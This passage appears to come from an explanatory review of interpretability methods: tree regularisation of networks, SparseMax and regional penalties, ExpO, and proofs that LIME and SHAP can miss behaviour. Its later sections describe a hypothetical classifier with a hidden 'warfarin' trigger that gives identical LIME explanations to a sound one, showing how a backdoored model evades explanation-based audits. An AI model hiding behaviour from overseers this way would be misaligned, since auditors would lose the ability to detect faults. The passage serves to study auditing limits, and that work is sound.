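The groups are meant to be ones that experts already recognise, but in tests on four public datasets, Wu and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to form them. Someone reading the trees would therefore also need an explanation of the clusters.

The obvious penalty is the sum of the groups' APLs. Its weakness is that training can reduce the sum by giving up on a group. Suppose group A has an APL of 2 and group B has an APL of 9, and training could make either of two changes:

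| Change | APL of A | APL of B | Sum | Largest | Extra wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Same answer for everyone in A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Simpler rule for B | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 30 |

Both changes lower the sum by 2, but the first causes fewer errors, especially if group A is small. Training would therefore tend to make the network useless for group A and leave group B's rule as complicated as before. Wu and colleagues saw this in an artificial task with two groups, where the sum penalty left one group with a trivial rule in both of the runs they show.

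Their solution is to penalise only the largest APL. The network then can't lower the penalty by giving everyone in group A the same answer, because group B's APL is still 9. It needs a simpler rule for group B. In the artificial task, this left both groups with simple rules that still distinguished between cases.

The same weakness could return in another form, though. The intensive care network predicts several outcomes, each with its own tree, and the penalty adds up the trees' APLs. In principle, training could make the predictions for one outcome trivial, allowing a longer tree for another.

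### How SparseMax selects the worst group

Penalising only the largest APL made training very slow. While the penalty simplifies the rule for group B, training can make the rule for group A more complicated to gain accuracy. Once A's paths are longer, the penalty switches to A and B's rule starts to grow again. On the public datasets, training took around 900 epochs to converge, nine times as long as with other penalties.

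Softmax, a common remedy, turns a list of numbers into weights that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting more weight. But it never gives a group a weight of exactly zero, and Wu and colleagues found that it oversimplified some groups, as the sum had.

They used SparseMax instead. It subtracts the same threshold from every group's APL, replaces any negative result with zero, and sets the threshold so that the results add up to 1. These results are the weights:

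| APLs of the groups | Threshold | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 2 | 8 | 1 and 0 |
| 9 and 8.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| 9, 8.8 and 3 | 8.4 | 0.6, 0.4 and 0 |

With APLs of 9 and 2, the whole penalty falls on the worse group, as before. But when there are two groups with APLs less than one test apart, both get some weight, so neither APL can grow freely while the other shrinks. SparseMax produced nearly the same networks as the plain maximum and took about a tenth as many epochs.

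Wu and colleagues compared the penalties on another artificial task. The correct boundary consists of five rectangles side by side, some shifted up and some down, and each rectangle is a group. They trained the network on only 250 points, some with wrong labels, and tested it on 5,000.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Mean APL over the five groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
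| One tree for all groups | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over groups | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Largest APL only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| SparseMax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The groups matched the hidden structure of the task exactly, which favoured the regional penalties. A hospital's care units may match the real differences between patients much less closely. Wu and colleagues also concede that a single tree might have captured the rectangles with very careful tuning.

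### Why the trees need pruning and a fixed seed

The estimator can only learn APL if each set of weights has one definite APL. This isn't guaranteed, because many trees can reproduce the same predictions. In the ventilator example, the 60 patients with low FiO2 leave after one test. If the tree then tested their sodium level but answered "no ventilator" either way, every prediction would stay the same, but those patients would go through two tests and APL would rise from 1.5 to 2.1. Pruning deals with this by removing any branch that does not affect performance on examples outside the tree's training data.

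The APL can also vary because common tree-fitting software saves time by considering only a random selection of the inputs when it chooses a test. Two runs on the same network can therefore give trees with different APLs. Wu and colleagues fix the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. They suggest averaging the APL over several fixed seeds if one seed might favour certain inputs.

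Regional training makes such errors worse because every group needs its own estimator, and a small change to the network can greatly change the tree for a small group. Completely random sets of weights also did more harm than good here, so Wu and colleagues replaced them with random blends of recent weights. If one weight had recent values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, a blend in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20% would set it to 0.32. The same proportions apply to all the other weights, so a blend stays close to networks produced during training.

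They measured the squared error of the estimated APL with and without these changes:

| | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Without blends | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With blends | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random tree-fitting | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Fixed seed | 0.024 | 0.371 |

On an artificial task with 25 groups, leaving out the blends gave much the same boundary as using no penalty, because the estimators were too poor to have any effect. Leaving out both pruning and the fixed seed gave oddly shaped boundaries.

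As with LIME, a fixed seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't make the chosen tree the only reasonable one.

The estimators also take time. On the intensive care data, a training epoch with an L2 penalty took 2.4 seconds. Computing the true APLs for 1,000 blends took 5.9 seconds with a single tree, and fitting the estimator took another 21.4 seconds. With five groups, these figures rose to 6.6 and 39.9 seconds. Developers can save time by refitting less often, but the estimator may then be out of date.

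### Training a network to suit local explanations

The same approach can make a network easier for LIME to explain. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalise a network during training if a linear model fits it badly near the training examples. Their method, ExpO, does the following for each example:

1. It draws random points close to the example.
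2. It gets the network's prediction for each point.
3. It fits a linear model to those predictions by least squares.
4. It adds the average squared error of that fit to the training cost.

Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 when a patient's breathing rate is slightly below its actual value, at that value, and slightly above it. The best-fitting straight line through these points gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so the penalty is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.02. The penalty would be zero if the probabilities were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, or any others that lie on a straight line, however steep.

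ExpO needs no equivalent of the path-length estimator, because the error of a least-squares fit changes smoothly with the network's weights. It takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because a linear model can fit a small number of points perfectly whatever the network does, so ExpO has to sample many points. Plumb and colleagues therefore also offer a version that needs less computation, which varies one randomly chosen input at a time.

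The two kinds of penalty favour different networks. A decision tree's output is flat between cutoffs and jumps at each one, and a straight line fits a jump badly. Plumb and colleagues point out that even small trees are difficult to explain with LIME, so a network that closely resembles a tree may be too.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets and a hospital mortality dataset. It improved the fidelity of explanations from LIME and a related method, MAPLE, by at least 25% on data the network had not seen. The full version of ExpO left accuracy about the same or slightly better. In one example from a housing dataset, the version that needs less computation cut the error of LIME's explanation from 1.15 for the ordinary network to 0.02. It also cut the number of inputs with a nonzero weight after rounding from 11 to seven. However, the tests measured fidelity very close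 to each input, so they provide little evidence about explanations over LIME's broad default neighbourhood for tables.

In a user study, 54 crowd workers had to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one input at a time, and they saw a new explanation after each change. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Of the 54, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 found the ordinary network's more useful and 15 had no preference. Some of those who preferred the ordinary network liked that its predictions could jump a long way towards the target, but these jumps were a sign that its explanations were inaccurate.

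The study hid the names of the inputs so that workers could not draw on what they knew about houses. It therefore tested whether people could predict the network's response, not whether they could spot an input the network should not be using. ExpO does not discourage such inputs either. It would not penalise a network whose output varied linearly with a patient's ID number, although LIME's explanation would be more likely to show the ID number's effect accurately.

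## What the trees revealed, and how well they match the network

The crowd workers who tried ExpO did not know what the inputs meant. Tree regularisation had more informed readers, because Wu and colleagues showed their trees to doctors, who could compare each test with what they knew about the illness. The 2017 paper used three collections of real data:

| | Sepsis | HIV | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
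| Source | 11,786 patients | 53,236 patients | 630 speakers, 6,303 recordings |
| One time step | an hour | 4 to 6 months | a brief slice of sound |
| Average length | 15 steps | 14 steps | 614 steps |
| Inputs per step | 35 | 40 | 26 |
| Outcomes predicted | 5 | 15 | 1 |

The HIV outcomes included whether treatment suppressed the virus, whether the patient's count of CD4 cells (immune cells that HIV destroys) fell dangerously low, and whether the patient struggled to take the drugs as prescribed. In the speech task, the network had to recognise stop consonants, such as "b" and "g", which are made by briefly blocking the flow of air.

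The test sets contained 7,986 HIV patients and 1,681 recordings. The paper gives 294 test patients for sepsis, probably a misprint for 2,947, the number left after training and validation.

### Accuracy at the same tree size

Wu and colleagues trained networks with the tree penalty and with L1 and L2 penalties at many strengths, then compared networks whose distilled trees had similar APLs. The tree penalty gave a higher AUC when the trees were small:

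| Task | APL | Gain in AUC over L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 10 to 15 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| HIV, trouble taking drugs | 19 to 25 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Speech | 20 to 30 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

L1 and L2 penalties are not designed to produce small trees, so they are fairly weak competitors. The paper's appendix allows a harder comparison. These are its results for predicting ventilation, with the APL averaged over the trees for all five sepsis outcomes:

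| Model | AUC for ventilation | Mean APL |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 6.5 |
| Decision tree fitted to the records | 0.851 | 15.2 |
| Network, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 18.8 |
| Network, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 12.2 |
| Network, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 9.6 |
| Network, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 5.2 |

A moderate penalty here shortened the average path by about a third and slightly raised the AUC. But the trees that Wu and colleagues showed to a sepsis specialist came from λ = 2,000, where the network had an AUC only 0.01 higher than logistic regression, a linear model that people can read directly. For one of the outcomes involving vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, the advantage was 0.02. At λ = 5,000, the network was far worse than logistic regression.

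The speech network lost more accuracy. Without the penalty it had an AUC of 0.962 and an APL of 69. At λ = 500 these fell to 0.900 and 28, which still beat an ordinary decision tree with an AUC of 0.867 and an APL of 59. Reducing the APL to 17 lowered the AUC to 0.708. The 2017 paper counts trees with an APL of up to 25 as small enough to follow by hand. But its authors also estimate that anything above 20 is extremely hard to follow, and by that standard no version of this network was both accurate and readable.

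Wu and colleagues got better figures from a hybrid, in which a hidden Markov model makes the basic prediction and a tree-regularised network corrects it. The hidden Markov model assigns each time step to one of a fixed number of states. On the speech task, a hybrid with 50 states reached an AUC of 0.929 with an APL of 10. However, the tree describes only the correction. The 50-state hidden Markov model alone had an AUC of 0.919, so someone who read the tree would still know little about where most of the accuracy came from.

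### What the doctors read in the trees

The sepsis specialist looked at trees for ventilation and for death in hospital. The ventilation tree tested FiO2, breathing rate, carbon dioxide and blood oxygen. He thought this was sensible, since all four measure how well a patient is breathing. He said the trees helped him decide whether to trust the network.

The mortality tree was stranger, giving some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the records. For example, a young patient might have had a fatal condition that none of the 35 inputs measured. An input attribution could have shown that age and organ failure mattered, but probably not that they combined in this way.

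The oddity may come partly from the tree, though. The tree and the network agreed on death in hospital 81% of the time, less often than on any other outcome. Before looking for a missing variable, an investigator would want to run the network on the patients in the strange branch and check that it also gives them a high risk.

The tree for predicting whether HIV patients would have trouble taking their drugs relied mainly on the amount of virus in their blood at the start and the number of earlier treatments. Clinicians working with Wu and colleagues confirmed that both were useful predictors. Patients with more virus tend to get worse faster and need several drugs at once, which makes a prescription harder to follow.

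These readings come from very few people, and the papers present them as comments, without a controlled test. Nobody planted a fault in a medical network to see whether a doctor would find it in the tree. A specialist may also be too easily reassured by familiar inputs, because the tree could use the right measurements with poor cutoffs.

Wu and colleagues checked the trees against a known rule in an artificial task. They generated 100 sequences with 14 yes-or-no inputs, seven of which were noise. The correct output was "yes" only when a hidden process was in its first state and the first input was on. The smallest tree they show output "yes" when the first and fourth inputs were on and the fifth was off. This is close to the true rule, because the fifth input is never on in the first state.

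The tree uses relevant inputs and leaves out the noise, but it gives only part of the rule. In that state the fourth input is on only half the time, so anyone who took the tree as a complete account would miss about half of the true "yes" cases.

### Separate trees for groups of patients

After the five-rectangles task, Wu and colleagues tested regional tree regularisation on four public datasets, with between 4,898 and 48,842 examples each. The tasks included predicting whether a bank customer would open an account and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With five groups per dataset, the regional penalty produced the most accurate networks at low APLs, roughly between 3 and 8. Strong L2 and single-tree penalties tended to produce networks that made the same prediction for every example.

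The networks without a penalty did poorly, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues deliberately let every network overfit by training it for the full 500 epochs, whereas a developer would normally stop once accuracy on held-out data began to fall.

For intensive care, the regions were either three bands of the organ failure score or five types of care unit. In both cases, the regional penalty produced accurate networks with small trees that the single-tree penalty did not. The ventilation tree for patients with low scores mostly predicted no ventilator, and the tree for those with high scores mostly predicted one.

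An intensive care specialist read nine of these trees and found that the groups matched how he already thought about patients. He confirmed that mental status should be a key factor in predicting ventilation, and asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the tree so that he could see its effect more clearly. He also noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation looked alike, and suggested grouping patients by ventilation status as well.

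The HIV experiment divided patients into four groups by their immune cell count at the start. A specialist worked through the trees by hand and noted that the mortality trees for patients with weaker immunity contained several more drugs, which fits the more aggressive treatment those patients need. Wu and colleagues also showed him two trees for one high-risk group, one distilled from the network and one fitted directly to that group's records. He preferred the distilled tree because it used more genetic information about the virus, which helped him reason about drug resistance. This is one person's opinion of one pair of trees, but it suggests that distilling a tree from a network can sometimes give it more informative tests.

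### Where the tree and the network disagree

Wu and colleagues report the following fidelity, or agreement between tree and network, on the test examples:

| Outcome | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Sepsis: death in hospital | 81% |
| Sepsis: death within 90 days | 88% |
| Sepsis: ventilation | 90% |
| Sepsis: vasopressors (two outcomes) | 92% and 93% |
| HIV: low CD4 count | 84% |
| HIV: treatment success | 88% |
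| HIV: trouble taking drugs | 90% |
| HIV: death, and onset of AIDS | 93% each |
| Speech: stop consonants | 85% |

The regional trees agreed with their networks on between 88% and 91% of examples.

At 90% agreement, the ventilation tree would contradict the network for about an hour and a half of the average sepsis patient's 15-hour record. If the network raised an alert during that time, a doctor who consulted the tree would find a path leading to "no ventilator", which would not explain the alert.

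High fidelity can also mean little when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a network predicts death in 10 of every 100 cases. A tree with no tests, which always predicts survival, would agree with the network 90% of the time but miss every predicted death. Wu and colleagues do not report this baseline with their fidelity figures. The figures also do not reflect how confident the network is, since probabilities of 51% and 99% both count as "yes".

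Some disagreement between the trees and the network is probably unavoidable, because the published trees appear to test only current values, while the network also keeps a summary of earlier hours. The network can treat two patients with the same current blood oxygen differently if one has been getting worse all morning, but such a tree cannot.

Wu and colleagues hoped that the network would follow simple rules for most cases and use its greater flexibility on the difficult ones, so they did not want it to agree perfectly with its tree. A network that matched its tree on every example would have learned exactly the tree's boundaries, and there would be no reason to use it instead of the tree. A developer can raise λ to bring the agreement close to 100%, but this makes the network less accurate.

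If that hope is right, the tree is least reliable for difficult patients, who are the ones a doctor is most likely to ask about. The reported accuracy is also the network's, even though the low APL describes the tree. If a network is right in 80% of cases and a tree agrees with it in 90%, the tree could be right in 70% to 90% of cases. A hospital that deploys the network gets the network's accuracy with an approximate description of how it decides. If the hospital deploys the tree instead, it needs to test the tree separately.

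A hospital could run the tree alongside the network and flag every disagreement, because a small tree takes very little computation. The doctor would at least know when not to rely on the tree. Agreement would be weaker evidence about the network's reasoning, because the two can give the same answer for different reasons. The tree might predict ventilation because FiO2 is high, and the network because breathing has worsened over six hours. Their predictions would differ for a patient with only one of those signs.

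### Whether another run gives the same tree

Retraining a network from different starting weights may produce a different tree. In the artificial task with the hidden process, Wu and colleagues trained ten networks with a strong penalty. Seven produced trees with the same structure, and the other three produced trees with the same main tests and some extra branches. The paper gives λ, the penalty strength, as 7,000 in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix. With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. On the sepsis data, they report that trees from repeated runs under a strong penalty differed by perhaps a few tests.

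The 2019 regional paper, however, reports that tree regularisation was unreliable even with a single tree, because repeated runs often found different solutions. The path-length estimator was also very sensitive to settings such as the size of the training steps. Pruning and fixed seeds were partly a response to these problems. The seven matching trees therefore show that the method can be stable on a small artificial problem, but a developer would need to repeat the test on each new task.

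### Training cost and network size

On the speech data, one pass through the training examples took 2,117 seconds for an ordinary network with a 10-number summary. It took 3,977 seconds with tree regularisation if the estimator was refitted during that pass. Since Wu and colleagues refitted it only every 25 passes, a pass took 2,191 seconds on average, less than 4% longer than for the ordinary network. On the sepsis data, a pass with refitting took about two and a half times as long as an ordinary one. Searching for a good λ multiplies the total training time.

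The networks were small. The largest in the 2017 paper's tables had a 100-number summary and 54,700 weights. Neither Wu and colleagues' papers nor the later comparison by Schaaf and colleagues, described below, applied tree regularisation to a large modern network such as a language model.

The design would be hard to scale up. The estimator takes in every weight of the network, so for a network with a billion weights, even an estimator with 25 hidden units would need more than 25 billion weights of its own. It is also unclear what the tree would test when the input is a long prompt. A patient's chart has 35 named measurements, but a prompt has no comparable list that a tree could use to reproduce a model's answer with a short series of yes-or-no questions.

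### When a small tree can imitate a complex model

A good imitation may require a large tree however carefully someone fits it. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied when this happens. They take a fixed classifier and a set of simple tests from which to build trees, and measure a tree's size by its depth, the longest path through it. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

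1. For some data, no tree built from these tests can match the classifier as closely as desired.
2. For any data, some tree comes as close as desired, but no limit on its depth, even one that depends on the accuracy required, holds for all data.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for any data and any desired accuracy.

Their example is a classifier that answers "yes" inside a disc of radius 1. If the tests can only use a point's height, the first case applies, because a point inside the disc can have the same height as a point outside it. If the tests can use straight lines in any direction, the second case applies. A tree can then surround the disc with a polygon, but the polygon needs more sides the closer the data lie to the circle.

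The third case applies if a gap around the disc never contains data. Suppose the gap runs from a radius of 1 to 1.1. The outline of an octagon drawn around the disc fits within this gap, so eight tests separate "yes" from "no" perfectly wherever the other points lie. If the gap is a tenth as wide, the polygon needs 23 sides.

The second case matters to anyone who moves a network between hospitals. A small tree might match the network well on a ward with few patients near the network's decision boundary, but badly on a ward with many. Nobody could detect this difference from a fidelity figure measured only on the first ward.

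The fixed depth in the third case can be enormous, which makes that case less reassuring. Many networks use units that replace negative sums with zero and otherwise do only linear arithmetic. Their decision boundaries consist of a finite number of flat pieces, so a tree with slanted tests can always reproduce them exactly, but it may need far more tests than anyone could read. Bressan and colleagues also assume that the classifier is fixed, whereas tree regularisation changes it so that a small tree fits. Their result explains why that change may be necessary, but not how much accuracy the classifier will lose.

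### A penalty that needs no tree during training

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, try to get small trees without a path-length estimator. They add two penalties to the training cost. The L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' sizes, leaves each unit with only a few inputs. The orthogonal penalty is zero when the weight lists of the units in a layer are perpendicular to one another and each has a length of 1, which discourages units from duplicating each other. Here are the penalties for three pairs of units with two inputs each:

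| Weights of the two units | L1 penalty | Orthogonal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Only the last pair of units does well on both penalties. Each unit depends on one input, as a test in a decision tree does, and together they cover both inputs. The penalties are simple formulas in the weights, so training can use their gradients directly.

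Schaaf and colleagues tested the method on the parabola task and seven public datasets of 150 to 100,000 examples each. On the parabola, only tree regularisation gave a network that was accurate and had a short APL. On the smallest public dataset, which covers iris classification, the two methods did about equally well. On the others, the combined penalty did better than L1 alone, the orthogonal penalty alone or an ordinary decision tree, though sometimes only slightly.

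They could not compare it with tree regularisation on most of the data, because they got satisfactory results from tree regularisation on only three small datasets. On the others, raising λ did not reliably shorten the paths. Where both methods worked, tree regularisation took 30 to 70 times as long. That gap is much larger than the one Wu and colleagues reported, probably because the networks here were so small that the estimator took up most of the time.

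Distilled trees agreed with networks trained under the combined penalty on 90% to 99% of test examples, and with networks trained without a penalty on 81% to 98%. Agreement improved most on hospital readmissions of patients with diabetes, rising from 81% to 92%.

Schaaf and colleagues also trained ten networks with the same settings and counted how often all ten distilled trees gave the same answer. For survival on the Titanic, a strong penalty gave an APL of 2.4, and each tree matched its own network on about 98% of passengers, but all ten trees agreed on only 70%. With a weaker penalty and an APL of 7.9, they agreed on every passenger. The pattern did not hold on every dataset, but it conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding that a strong penalty makes trees more stable. A single distilled tree may therefore reflect one training run rather than a pattern in the data.

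A tree can also be too short to be informative. One of Schaaf and colleagues' networks judged whether mushrooms were edible, and its tree had a single test, whether the mushroom had no odour. They point out that we can learn little about the network from this tree, whereas a tree with an average path length (APL) of 6.1 showed which features worked together.

### Starting from a tree

Tree regularisation pulls a network towards a tree, whereas *TreePIN²* (Wang, Sun and Chen, 2026) first fits a decision tree to the data and translates it into the network's starting weights. Each test becomes a pair of units that give each branch a value between 0 and 1, which changes gradually near the cutoff. Further units combine the values along a path by adding them one at a time and subtracting 1 after each addition, with a minimum of zero. Two tests with values of 0.9 give 0.8, and a third with the same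 value reduces this to 0.7. The tree's predictions set the output weights, and ordinary training then adjusts the whole network.

After 50 epochs, this way of choosing starting weights gave the best or joint best average result on ten of the 12 tasks, with 20 runs each. Training progressed faster early on, but by then the advantage over the two most common methods was not statistically significant.

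The method is designed for accuracy, and nothing in it keeps the trained network close to the tree. On a task with handwritten digits, the average score rose from 47% before training to 97% after. The trained network also did better than its original tree on 11 of the 12 tasks, so its predictions must have moved away from the tree's. To use that tree as an explanation, a developer would have to measure its fidelity again after training. A penalty for moving away from the tree might keep the two closer, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

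### Closeness to a readable algorithm

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on a forum about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), treats tree regularisation as one example of a broader idea. A developer would choose a decision tree or another algorithm that people understand, measure how well it can approximate a network, and penalise the network during training if the approximation is poor.

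The post also proposes a looser standard than simulability. An algorithm would meet it if someone could study the algorithm for a few hours and then carry it out with pen and paper, however long that took. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, would pass, although nobody could carry it out fast enough to play a normal game. A large network would fail, because nobody could remember its weights. An algorithm could meet this standard and still be much more capable than a person, which is unlikely for a small decision tree on a hard task.

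A commenter on the post asked what happens if something goes wrong in the 10% to 15% of cases where the tree and the network disagree. The post's author had no ready answer and did not endorse tree regularisation as a safety strategy. Another commenter expected a task such as image classification to need a large tree even with the penalty.

The author hoped that such a penalty would make a network easier to inspect by other means, even if nobody read the approximating algorithm. Wu and colleagues did not test this, since they judged each network by its distilled tree. Plumb and colleagues' point that LIME struggles with tree-like models is a reason for caution. Researchers could test the hope by planting the same fault in networks trained with and without the penalty, then checking whether people who never saw the trees find the fault more often in the penalised networks.

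## What a list of influential inputs cannot establish

Researchers who plant a fault in a network know which inputs trigger it, so they can use LIME to explain the network's outputs on those inputs. A hospital checking a network it has bought may not have any inputs that trigger a fault. LIME can then give the same explanations for a sound network and a dangerous one, whatever kernel width and number of perturbed copies the hospital chooses.

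### Two classifiers with the same explanations

Suppose a text classifier estimates the probability that a referral letter is urgent. Classifier A is sound. Classifier B gives the same output as A for every letter that doesn't contain the word "warfarin", the name of a blood-thinning drug, and a probability of zero for every letter that does. Take any letter without the word and run LIME on both classifiers with the same settings and random seed:

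1. LIME makes its copies by deleting words. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, each copy therefore contains only words that were already in the text, so no copy contains "warfarin".
2. A and B give the same output for any text without that word, so they give the same output for every copy.
3. LIME computes its explanation from the copies, their closeness weights and the classifier's outputs. All of these are the same for A and B, so the explanations are the same too.

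R² is also the same for both, so a good fit is not reassuring. If the seeds differed, the two explanations would differ only by sampling noise. More copies would reduce this noise but would not distinguish A from B. The proof doesn't require a linear surrogate, so a tree fitted to the same copies would fail in the same way.

The proof requires that deleting words cannot create the trigger. This condition holds when the trigger is a single word but can fail when it is a phrase, since deleting "very" from "not very good" produces "not good".

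The words LIME lists may well influence both classifiers' predictions for that letter, but the explanation contains no information about letters that mention warfarin.

### Images, tables and distilled trees

The argument also applies to images, with little change. Suppose two networks give different outputs only for photos that contain a certain sticker. LIME tests a network by covering patches of a photo with a plain colour, which cannot add a sticker. It therefore gives the same explanations for both networks on any photo without the sticker, unless one of them reacts to the plain colour itself.

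The argument applies only partly to tables. LIME draws replacement values from a reference dataset, which Garreau and von Luxburg note need not be the data that trained the model. For an input with named categories, LIME chooses replacements according to how often each category occurs in that dataset, as reported in *LimeOut* (2020), a paper on making models fairer. A category missing from the dataset never appears in a copy. If a newly opened care unit were missing, two networks that differed only for its patients would get identical explanations for everyone else. If the unit is common in the dataset, the copies include it, and the explanations can differ even for a patient outside it.

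LIME's random copies are less likely to include a rare combination of values than any one of those values alone. If each input has four equally likely ranges, about one copy in 1,024 has five particular inputs in their top ranges, so 5,000 copies would include about five such cases. For ten inputs, the rate is about one in a million, and the 5,000 copies would probably include none.

A distilled tree can also miss a trigger. If none of the examples used to fit the tree contains the trigger, two networks that differ only on inputs with the trigger give the same answers on those examples and, with a fixed seed, produce the same tree. The tree is also equally faithful to both networks on test examples without the trigger. Because the tree draws on the whole dataset rather than one patient, its examples are more likely to include the trigger, but a few such examples may not be enough to produce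 a branch.

### Explaining more inputs

The hospital could expose the fault by using LIME to explain a single letter that contains "warfarin". Some of LIME's copies of the letter would lack the word, and B's output for those copies would jump from zero to A's value. LIME would therefore give "warfarin" a large negative weight.

However, LIME can reveal a word's influence only if someone has a letter containing that word. If one letter in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including such a letter. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 letters, or 25 hours at three seconds per explanation. Even if the sample includes the letter, SP-LIME might leave it out of its short selection, because its importance score is higher for words that appear in many explanations. A word with a weight of 0.6 in one explanation scores 0.77, while a word with a weight of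 0.05 in 400 explanations scores 4.5.

Explaining all of the hospital's letters won't help if the word appears in none of them, perhaps because the drug is new. The hospital could instead insert words into a letter and watch the output. Trying 50,000 words one at a time would expose B, and would take as many queries as ten LIME explanations. Trying every pair would take 1.25 billion queries, and a fault might depend on three words or on the meaning of a sentence.

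In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for tabular data. They consider a user who knows a model's prediction and what kind of model produced it. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, because learning about a tiny region around the patient is enough to meet it.

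Many explanations of a model's decision are uninformative about its other predictions when the model could be arbitrarily complex. For example, the function 0.5*x* − 0.001 sin(1000*x*) stays within 0.001 of a line with slope 0.5, but its own slope at zero is −0.5. Someone who knew only that slope would expect the output to fall as *x* rises. Günther and colleagues show that if a user knows only that a model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere, its slope at one point is uninformative about its predictions elsewhere. SHAP is similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree's depth is below some limit.

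The paper's negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy each one by behaving differently in a tiny region. The paper describes LIME as computing a variant of the gradient, but does not prove a separate theorem for it.

Their standard is strict in requiring an explanation to rule things out with certainty. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so a hospital that has seen 500 sensible explanations might reasonably think a sudden reversal unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. In the warfarin example, at least, the 500 explanations would be equally likely under both classifiers, so they would give no reason to favour A.

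### What the impossibility theorems cover

Attributions can also mislead about the very patient they explain. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model's output changes when one input moves a little, for example whether faster breathing would raise or lower the probability of ventilation. Their main theorem has four conditions:

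- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction over a set of baseline cases.
- The method is linear, in the sense that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- Some baseline cases have values of the input outside the range the user is asking about.
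- The model could be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of recognising each model whose output falls, it has at most a 20% chance of recognising some models whose output rises.

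A small invented example shows why. Two models estimate the probability of ventilation from breathing rate alone, measured as a distance from this patient's rate:

| Breathing rate | −2 | −1 | 0 (this patient) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose the baseline consists of two patients, with breathing rates of −2 and 2. Both models predict 0.3 on average for these patients, so a complete method attributes 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to breathing rate in both cases. Yet slightly faster breathing raises A's output and lowers B's. If the baseline average were 0.5, the attribution would be zero, although both outputs would still change with breathing rate.

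Researchers have drawn this kind of conclusion about eligibility rules for cancer trials. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that took attributions near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival.

The theorem covers SHAP and, for suitably smooth models, Integrated Gradients. It does not apply to LIME, which is neither complete nor linear in the required sense. In the example above, a linear fit to points close to the patient would have a positive slope for A and a negative one for B. This example does not make LIME reliable in general, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested it alongside the other methods.

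They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used each method to judge which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to a given input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient-based methods did much better than guessing on some tables but not on others, and every method was close to guessing on images. Their version of LIME made small random changes to each input and treated single pixels as the pieces of an image, so the results are weak evidence about the usual version, which covers up whole patches.

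Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than *L* times the change in an input, and the user wants to detect a change in output of at least ε when the input moves by up to δ. Their simple test tries *n* random values and never raises a false alarm. It detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ.

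With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when inputs change together. Detecting a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time takes an estimated 20,000 queries. This is only as many as four LIME explanations of a text use, but the user must know *L* and already suspect the watermark.

### Why methods disagree

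Someone unsure about one attribution method might check it against another, but the two may disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if they listed different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against the prediction.

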